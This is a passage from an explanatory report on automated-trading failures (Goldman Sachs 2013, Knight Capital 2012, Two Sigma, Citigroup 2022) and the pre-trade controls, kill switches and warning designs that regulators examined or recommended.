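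Goldman's price check was looser before the market opened than during normal hours. The SEC concluded that limits like the daytime ones would have caught thousands of the orders. Another control, which the firm called a circuit breaker, blocked outgoing messages once they exceeded a certain rate, but it applied only to Goldman's own orders. Control staff lifted these blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*.

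The employee who lifted the blocks worked in a monitoring unit called Mission Control. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that nobody had told the unit about the new system, and that the employee did not get authorisation from the options traders. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that he believed he had the authority, and that no one objected. Exclusive control by the broker offered no protection here, because the employee worked for the broker. Goldman had not made clear which staff could make that decision.

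Before the market opened, Goldman stopped creating the orders and began cancelling them, but it was too late to cancel them all. About 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but it lost $38 million, mostly because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on erroneous trades. These changes came at the expense of the traders on the other side. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

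The SEC also criticised Goldman's capital threshold, although it played no part in the incident. The firm calculated its capital use only every 30 minutes, left several business units out of the calculation for months, and had no automatic way to stop orders once it passed the threshold. An aggregate limit can stop a fast program only if the running total is up to date. In 30 minutes, the faulty program in the SEC's 2010 example would enter orders worth $10.8 billion.

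### What examiners still find

Both kinds of failure persist. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) describes firms that set limits too high for their business or could not show why they had chosen those limits. Some changed credit limits during the day without requiring approval, or did not ensure that temporary increases were reversed. Some used several control systems without considering a customer's activity across all of them. Others let an exchange set their limits, or exempted certain types of order from price checks.

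FINRA had found similar problems the year before, including missing order limits and firms relying too heavily on outside vendors, according to GRIP's *FINRA releases 2025 Regulatory Oversight Report*. The article does not report how many firms had each problem.

FINRA also describes better practices. Some firms give staff written steps for handling an order that a soft block has stopped, require them to record why they released it, and have a supervisor review the reasons. Some hold back market orders that are large compared with a stock's average daily volume. Others note the price when the first child order goes out and measure how far later child orders move it. This kind of check suits errors like the Tyco one better than a cap on order size does.

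### Kill switches and the CFTC's principles

US securities regulators recommend a kill switch but do not require one. Rule 15c3-5 makes brokers reject new orders that would breach a limit, but orders already waiting at an exchange can still trade, as Goldman's did. FINRA's *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* (Regulatory Notice 15-09) lists practices that firms "should consider", including being able to disable an algorithm quickly and "with a minimal number of steps", trying out new algorithms on a small scale, and limiting traders' ability to override controls.

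In 2013 the CFTC sought comment on a series of possible risk controls for futures trading, and in 2015 it proposed a detailed rule called Regulation Automated Trading. The rule would have required the firms it covered to limit the size and frequency of their orders, and to have a way to halt their programs and cancel waiting orders. It would also have given regulators access to firms' source code without a subpoena, which trading firms strongly opposed.

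The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three short principles instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must also apply its own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The principles do not require trading firms to have a kill switch. Under an older CFTC rule, brokers that clear futures trades must also screen electronic orders against limits.

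The SEC specified the kinds of check that brokers must run and let them set the thresholds. The CFTC's principles let exchanges choose both the kinds of check and the thresholds. Some commenters on the SEC's rule wanted exchanges to do more of the checking, because an exchange can treat every order on its market the same way. However, an exchange cannot see what a customer is doing elsewhere, so it is poorly placed to enforce a limit on the customer's total exposure. The SEC kept the main duty with brokers and allowed them to use exchanges' tools.

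### Whether the rule has reduced harm

The rule banned naked access, but some brokers still let customers trade without proper checks. In November 2014 Wedbush Securities admitted breaking the rule by giving thousands of "essentially anonymous" overseas traders access to US markets, according to The Star. The first enforcement case, over Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012, had ended in a $12 million fine, as Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* reports.

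The failures at Knight, Merrill Lynch and Goldman all came after brokers had to start complying with the rule in July 2011. They show that requiring firms to have limits was not enough to make the limits effective. The required checks may still be useful, because the SEC's complaint was that the firms had not put adequate ones in place.

Successes are harder to count, because a blocked order does no harm and rarely becomes public. Comparing the number of erroneous trades before and after 2011 would not isolate the rule's effect, because pauses and price bands for individual shares came in during the same few years and would also have prevented some bad trades. The case for the rule therefore rests mainly on examples of errors that a particular check would probably have stopped, as tighter price limits probably would have at Goldman.

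Brokers objected to the cost before the rule took effect. Some said the rule would duplicate work they already did, and others said the yearly review and certification would take supervisors away from other projects. The SEC replied that careful firms would need to change little. One commenter warned that using risk software independent of the customer could cause delays that would "destroy the business model" for some options traders. Goldman could have lost $500 million in one morning, which suggests that the checks can be worth a lot. But one case cannot show that the benefits exceed the costs, because every broker has to pay for the checks and few will ever have such an accident.

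Brokers also complained that the rule was vague about thresholds. One feared that the SEC would penalise firms without narrower limits for particular shares or industries, and another feared that a check for duplicates would reject genuine orders. The SEC wanted flexibility because a broker with only retail clients needs different limits from one that serves high-frequency traders, which is a good reason not to set one limit for everyone. Limits also need to vary by stock, because a cap that suits a stock trading 79,000 shares a day would be far too low for one trading tens of millions.

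Firms have a reason to set their limits too high. A broker that rejects an order can lose a trade or annoy a customer, while a loose limit rarely causes harm, and much of that harm falls on other investors. At Merrill Lynch, managers of the businesses that wanted to trade chose many of the limits, and the SEC penalised the firm only after years of disruptions.

Regulators could let firms set the numbers but require each cap to be a percentage of the stock's usual daily volume. With a cap of 10%, the limit for the stock that traded 79,000 shares a day would have been 7,900 shares instead of 5 million. The same cap would have stopped the 400,000-share Anadarko order, which was about 12% of average daily volume. It would also delay some genuine large trades, which would need a person's approval.

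## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning because its software kept buying and selling shares after it had filled customers' orders. The broker accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, some of it for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's first case under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

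### Nine years of leftover code

Knight's order router, SMARS, took parent orders from other parts of the firm's systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run.

Power Peg had depended on a counter that totalled the shares traded for each parent order. Once the total reached the quantity the customer wanted, the router stopped sending child orders. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders indefinitely if switched on.

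The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new program for individual investors' orders on 1 August 2012. The SEC approved it on 3 July, which left brokers less than a month to get ready. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) counted 35 rule changes the exchange had already made that year, most of them minor.

Knight wrote new router code for the program and meant it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code the router runs. Once Power Peg was gone, a "yes" would start the new code instead.

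Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. On seven servers a "yes" now started the new code, and on the eighth it still started Power Peg.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router.

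Each surplus child order looked like any other small order. The eighth server, later joined by others, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That averages roughly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 100 shares per trade.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, spread across 80 stocks. It was also short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012).

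The exchange let most of the trades stand. It cancelled only those at least 30% away from the opening price, in six of the 140 stocks it reviewed, according to Bloomberg's *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. The firmer cancellation standards adopted after the flash crash gave other traders certainty, but they left Knight, unlike Goldman Sachs a year later, with nearly all of its unwanted positions.

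Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said in a statement published by the law firm CMS (2012) that those standards and the new single-stock trading pauses had limited the effect on the market. But pausing one stock does not disconnect the broker causing the trouble, and Knight's router was trading in more than 150 stocks.

Knight first put its loss at $440 million. Knight Capital (2012) later reported $461.1 million, including related costs. In a filing excerpted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the company told investors that there had been substantial doubt about its survival. On 6 August a group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million in return for preferred stock convertible into most of the company.

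### What Knight's staff could see and do

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when one of Knight's systems began sending e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Orders meant for trading before the market opened had triggered these messages. A group of staff received 97 of them by the opening at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did read them might still not have been alarmed, since the wording suggests that a retired function was safely off.

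After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitor, PMON, displayed positions after trades had taken place. It raised no automatic alerts and did not show each account's limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when volume was heavy, as it was that morning. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

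The exchange's chief executive said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced's *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown?* A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts the call at about 9:35. The Journal's unnamed sources said the exchange had to call several times before deciding to shut Knight off.

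Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. Two people told Bloomberg that the staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause.

In one attempted repair, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working properly. This spread the fault, because the earlier version contained Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. Those seven servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Suspecting the newest code was reasonable, and going back to an earlier version is a common remedy.

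Knight therefore spent most of the delay on diagnosis. A $460 million loss over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute. If Knight had disconnected the router at 9:40, five minutes after the exchange's reported call, it would have lost about $100 million at that rate, and probably less, because the faulty trading seems to have started slowly. Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong. Doing so would have interrupted service to customers, but Knight told its market-making clients that morning to send their orders elsewhere, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*.

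### A $2 million limit that blocked nothing

The 33 Account already had a limit of $2 million on its gross position, a measure that adds long and short positions together instead of letting them cancel out. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. A rough calculation gives the time it would have taken the router to reach it:

$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion of unwanted positions

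$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds

The true time was probably longer, because the calculation uses an average rate. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that total volume on the exchange was only 12% above normal in the first minute, rose to 116% above by the third, and peaked at 9:58. If positions built up at a tenth of the average rate at first, the router would have reached the limit after about eight seconds.

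The calculation also uses Knight's net position in each stock, which leaves out shares it bought and then sold. In an early analysis reported by the International Business Times, the market-data firm Nanex thought the router was repeatedly buying Exelon shares at the offer and selling them at the lower bid. Nanex estimated that each pair of trades lost about 15 cents and that there were about 40 pairs a second. It blamed test software running in the live market by mistake, an explanation that does not appear in the SEC's order. Such pairs of trades lose money without enlarging the position, so a position limit can miss them. A cap on the total value traded would count both trades in each pair, and the router would have reached a $2 million cap of that kind sooner.

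A $2 million hard block might have been impractical. The account held several kinds of position, so ordinary business might have reached the limit on a busy day. To be useful, the block would also have had to stop the router, which carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight might therefore reasonably have wanted a higher limit. The table shows larger limits, using the same average rate and assuming a loss of about 7% of the position, as on the full $6.65 billion.

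| Limit on unwanted positions | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $1 billion | Nearly 7 minutes | $70 million |
| No working limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The loss estimates in the upper rows are probably too high, because some of the 7% came from price moves that Knight's own trading caused. Even a limit 100 times as large as the one on the 33 Account would have prevented about 97% of the loss.

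With position figures 30 seconds old, the router would have added about $75 million of positions after passing the limit. A block that relied on PMON could therefore have come late, but still long before 45 minutes had passed. One of Knight's trading groups already used automatic shutdown for certain strategies, which stopped when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

### Which controls would have been enough

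Several controls could have averted the failure or kept it small without help from any other.

| Control | On 1 August 2012 | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Second check of the installation | Not required | Yes, if the checker looked at all eight servers |
| Retest of Power Peg in 2005 | Not done | Yes, if Knight then repaired or deleted the code |
| Alerts based on the e-mails | E-mails sent, but not as alerts | Probably, if someone understood them before 9:30 |
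| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Missing | Yes, if it blocked surplus orders |
| Cap on each order's price | Did not cover these orders | No |
| Firm-wide capital limit | Not connected to order entry | Yes, for keeping the loss small |
| Procedure for disconnecting | Missing | No, but it could have saved most of the money |

The price cap stopped an order from going more than 9.5% beyond the best price available when the router received the parent order. It exempted orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even without the exemption, Knight could have kept trading every stock whose price moved less than 9.5%. A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, because trades averaged about 100 shares.

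The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the whole event. That would have been the easiest remedy, but it guards only against faulty installations. Comparing the orders that leave a router with the orders that enter it works whatever the cause, since a router that has received an order for 300 shares should not send orders for 30,000. The capital limit also works for many kinds of fault. It allows some damage first, but it can catch faults that arise before an order reaches the router, which the comparison would miss.

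Knight checked for mistaken orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally. These checks took place before orders reached the router, which then created the surplus orders.

An earlier accident had given Knight a reason to look for such gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether it could stop mistaken orders from other systems. Its compliance reviews mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, much as Merrill Lynch's did. According to SEC (2013), Daniel Hawke, who ran the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned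 and what would then limit the harm.

### Who decided to buy and sell

The customers decided on the 212 original orders, but nobody decided on the surplus trades. Those trades were in whichever stocks the customers had named. The customers' orders should also have fixed the quantities, but with the counter disabled, the quantities had no upper limit.

No one at Knight chose to run Power Peg, whereas the fund company in the flash crash had chosen the rule that did the damage, with its 9% rate and no price limit. Over nine years, people at Knight left old code in place, moved a counter, reused a flag and missed a server. None of these acts would have caused the failure alone. If Knight had used a new flag, for example, the old code on the eighth server would probably have ignored it.

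After the opening, people who could see the positions growing left the router connected, which was the closest anyone came to deciding to trade. They may have thought they were repairing a system, but each extra minute committed the firm to more trades. Without a procedure, it was also unclear who could cut off a major part of the business on a suspicion, and an engineer who did so might have expected blame if the suspicion proved wrong. A written rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have settled that question before anyone was under pressure.

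Knight was legally responsible for the trades even though no person had chosen them, so it bore the losses and paid the SEC's penalty.

### Two Sigma and the power to edit a model

Changes to code at Knight accidentally altered what the firm traded. An employee of Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades with computer models, allegedly used code changes to alter that firm's trades deliberately. Two Sigma agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges over its weak controls on changes to live models, according to CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026).

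The SEC sued the employee, Jian Wu, that September. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) says that he secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Two Sigma used the models to forecast how securities would perform and decide what to trade for clients. Wu allegedly claimed that his models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them largely duplicate the forecasts of the firm's other models.

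The SEC alleges that, as a result, Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts and concentrations it had not intended. Some clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against Wu. According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the firm approved Wu's models, and he changed their parameters after their release. He was paid about $23 million for one year. When the firm discovered the changes, he allegedly made more to hide them. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and no court had tested the allegations. Bloomberg's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that Wu, in his own filing, blamed the "inadequacy of Two Sigma's controls" on a feud between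 the firm's founders.

If the allegations are true, Wu had real authority over what Two Sigma's models did, although the firm had formal authority over them. The firm would have been trading clients' money using versions of the models it had not approved. Anyone who can change a live model's parameters can change its trades without placing an order or getting one approved.

The limits that would have saved Knight would probably not have exposed the changes to Two Sigma's models. Knight's router produced thousands of times more trades than its customers had asked for, while Two Sigma's altered models could produce trades of ordinary size in securities the firm was allowed to hold. Regularly comparing the models' forecasts might have revealed that the forecasts of supposedly independent models had become similar. Otherwise, Two Sigma needed to require a second person's approval and a record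 for every change to a live model.

The CFA Institute article, an opinion piece about AI agents that manage investments, recommends a similar separation. It argues that the important decision moves from the individual trade to the design of the system, and that no single team should be able to increase an agent's autonomy quietly. However, misleading evidence can undermine a second approval. Prosecutors say Wu also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, so a reviewer who relied on his results could have approved a misleading model. The reviewer would have needed to test the models independently, on data Wu had not chosen.

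## Citigroup, 2 May 2022: warnings a trader could override

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The firm's software displayed 711 warnings. The trader overrode those that could be overridden, and an algorithm sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. At Knight Capital, by contrast, nobody had approved the unwanted trades.

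Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on the main figures.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares from many countries. The deal exposed the firm to a fall in share prices, and the trader wanted to hedge part of its European exposure by selling a basket of shares. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

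PTE let traders enter the size of a basket either as a dollar value or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the total, but looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price. The data feed that supplied the price had failed, so PTE used a default value of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which matched the figure the trader had in mind. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader clicked "Execute" without looking at them.

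### The order's path through the controls

The order then met a series of controls, some automatic and some that depended on the trader.

| Stage | What the control tested | Effect | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in PTE | More than $2 billion or 200 million shares in one stock | Removed 58 orders worth $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft blocks in PTE | More than $100 million in the basket, or $50 million or 30% of average daily volume in one stock | None, because the trader overrode them | $196 billion |
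| Final confirmation | Whether the trader clicked "OK" | None | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading system | Missing data and closed markets | Removed seven orders worth $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | Four controls, including limits on message rates and price moves | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $25 billion in 42 orders |
| Cancellation by the trader | – | Ended the sale at 09:10:30 | $1.4 billion already sold |

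At 08:56, a single pop-up showed the trader the warnings from both the hard and soft blocks. Only 18 of its 711 lines were visible at a time, and reading the rest would have meant scrolling through another 39 screens. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down.

The last warning on the list came from the $100 million soft block on the whole basket, the only control in PTE that checked the total. The same lack of market data affected this warning, which read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" was the firm's term for a basket's total value.) Even a trader who scrolled to the end would not have learned how large the order was.

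The second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", was clearer. It showed the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Automatic controls removed or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%, while the two steps that required the trader's agreement stopped none of it. The automatic controls were still far from adequate. After the hard blocks removed more than half of the basket, the remainder was almost 3,400 times the intended sale. The seven orders worth $7 billion failed for reasons unrelated to their size, and most of the later suspensions seem to have come from limits on how quickly the system sent messages.

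Unlike the seller in the 2010 flash crash, who set no price condition at all, Citigroup had a limit on price moves, but it was too loose to matter much. It suspended an order once the stock's price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the limit suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

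### Fourteen minutes of selling

The trader had chosen a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which spreads an order over the day according to how much of the stock usually trades at each time. Because it follows past volume, it does not speed up in response to its own selling, unlike the 2010 program. In just under 14 minutes, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received, at about $100 million a minute.

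A separate team normally monitored these orders, but its staff were on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up. The covering desk usually watched clients' orders. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46 its monitoring system displayed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and showed that they all came from one desk and one trader. Nobody on the covering desk escalated them. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause.

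A third team watched for signs of disorderly markets. Its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts that should have reached the team. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen, only to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected the desk to be long by $1.075 billion, but it was short by $800 million and the short position was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and cancelled the order after several attempts. This took three and a half minutes, during which the algorithm would have sold another $350 million at its average rate.

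This screen worked where 711 warnings had not, probably because it contradicted what the trader expected to see. The faulty value field had matched those expectations. If the covering desk had understood its alerts and had the order cancelled within three minutes, the algorithm, at its average rate, would have sold about $300 million instead of $1.4 billion. That would have saved Citigroup money but might have helped other investors less, because much of the fall in prices happened in the first five minutes.

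### Falling prices, losses and fines

The MSCI Europe index excluding the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Sweden's main index fell about 8%, one of the largest drops. Fortune (2022) reported falls of more than 5% in Belgium and about 3% in France and the Netherlands, and Cyprus Mail (2022) reported that shares also fell in Denmark and Norway. Most of the losses were brief. The Swedish index ended the day 1.9% lower, according to Global Trading's *Citigroup blames fat finger for European market crash*.

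Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* put the temporary fall in the value of European shares at €300 billion, more than 200 times what Citigroup sold. Trading was thin because London was closed for a public holiday. John Plassard of the bank Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the real problem was "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered". The regulators say only that the sales coincided with the fall, but judging by the timing, Citigroup's orders almost certainly started it.

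Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, reviewed the trades and saw no reason to cancel them, according to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022). So anyone whose stop-loss order had sold shares there near the low had to accept that price.

Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of the value of the shares sold, and its fines came to more than that. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The German regulator, BaFin, fined the group's German company a further €12.975 million (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). That company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London, but BaFin still held it responsible (Markets Media, 2024).

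Citigroup told Banking Dive that the case "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". This is accurate but incomplete, because the regulators fined the firm for the controls that let the error reach the market. Citigroup's London company did not dispute the FCA's findings.

### Why people click through warnings

Two related tendencies offer a better explanation for the clicks than inexperience, because the trader was experienced. Much of the research on these tendencies concerns doctors rather than traders.

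Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings as they multiply, particularly when many are uninformative. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians' software showed them roughly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 alerts about allergies and drug interactions. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

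Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. These figures come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

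The evidence is less clear on whether people simply get used to a warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that false alarms can create. Ancker and colleagues found no steady decline in responses to six new reminders, though they cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own results suggest that removing uninformative warnings would help more than changing a warning's appearance, which might help if habit were the main cause.

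Citigroup's pop-up gave too many warnings, and too many of them were of no use to the trader. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed it and sent orders with the wrong price limits, causing a small loss. According to the PRA, that trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An experienced user had good reason to expect the next one to be unimportant too.

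Overriding a warning is often the right decision. In a hospital emergency department, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that most alerts did not fit the patient's situation and that doctors mostly responded appropriately. Override rates differ widely between systems. Doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, which drew on a sample of 46,212, doctors accepted 71–78% of medication alerts. A high override rate may therefore be due more to the warnings than to the people who see them.

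Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

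| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the figures do not measure how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

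Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

The trader's reliance on the value field resembles automation bias, since the software gave a wrong figure and the trader ignored correct ones nearby. But the mistake did not require unusual trust in the machine, because the field showed 58 million, which is what the trader would have expected to see if they had entered the order correctly, as they believed they had.

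### Whether a better warning would have worked

The FCA called the pop-up poorly designed and said that a good one makes traders pause and review their order. More forceful warnings appear to change behaviour. A randomised trial described by Penn Medicine tested a nearly hard stop for clinicians about to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with it. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts in the group with the stop, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

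The university ended the trial after six months because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, although none were harmed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only alerts that interrupt the user have support from randomised trials, but it cites the same delays as a reason for caution. Other proposed remedies include ranking alerts by severity and requiring clinicians to justify overriding the most severe ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that these have proved feasible at single hospitals, but that is weaker evidence than a large trial would give.

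The final confirmation box gave the total in one place, and the trader still clicked "OK", which suggests that a clearer warning might not have been enough. A defender of warnings could reply that the box came straight after a pop-up traders were used to dismissing and, if it appeared for every order, was a routine step rather than a warning. Both explanations are plausible, and the notices do not record what the trader was thinking.

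A better design would require the trader to enter information instead of confirming it. If the box had asked for the basket's total value in dollars, the trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and PTE could have rejected the order because the figures did not match. ESMA's guidance, issued after the crash, similarly recommends that traders re-enter or revise an order's details before overriding a soft block. Doing this for every order would be tiresome, so a firm would need to reserve it for unusually large ones. Designers of approval requests for AI agents face the same trade-off.

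Hard blocks also do less harm in trading than in medicine. A patient may need the blocked drug at once, but a limit of several billion dollars doesn't affect a desk that wants to sell $58 million of shares. The few traders who need to exceed the limit can ask someone else for approval.

### What the trader, the algorithm and the firm decided

The trader decided to hedge, chose the European index and the VWAP algorithm, and intended to sell $58 million. They then clicked "Execute", "Override soft warnings" and "OK", which authorised a sale of $196 billion that they had never considered making. Their approval was not a second decision, because the same person was relying on the same mistaken belief each time.

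The algorithm set the timing and size of each child order but not the total, and it worked as Citigroup expected.

Citigroup decided how much a trader could do alone by choosing which limits the trader could override. Its limits on each stock in a basket were hard, meaning the trader could not override them, but its limit on the basket as a whole was only a soft one. A London trader with a basket of 349 stocks could therefore in principle send an order for nearly $700 billion, because the hard limits allowed up to $2 billion and 200 million shares in each stock. The intended sale averaged about $166,000 per stock, roughly a twelve-thousandth of the $2 billion limit.

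Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on a basket's total value since May 2013, most recently set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. A hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume would also have cancelled it. PTE already applied that limit to orders that went straight to the market, but not to those that went through the algorithms. The notices do not explain why the London desk lacked either control. The omission may have been an oversight rather than a choice, but it left the decision to the trader.

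Citigroup's internal auditors had also warned in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders using another system changed a limit on order value about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. They raised the limit in 31 of those cases. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls, though it acknowledged that Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff found during the period.

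Within three days of the crash, Citigroup cut the hard limit for each stock to $250 million, and on 13 May it added a $4 billion hard block on whole baskets in London. That block would stop another error like this one. But a trader who typed one extra zero would create a $580 million basket, which is below the $4 billion block and above the $100 million soft limit, so stopping it would again depend on the trader reading the warning.

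## European kill-switch rules and what a kill switch can stop

Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken sale. EU law requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch, which lets it cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. US securities regulators only recommend one.

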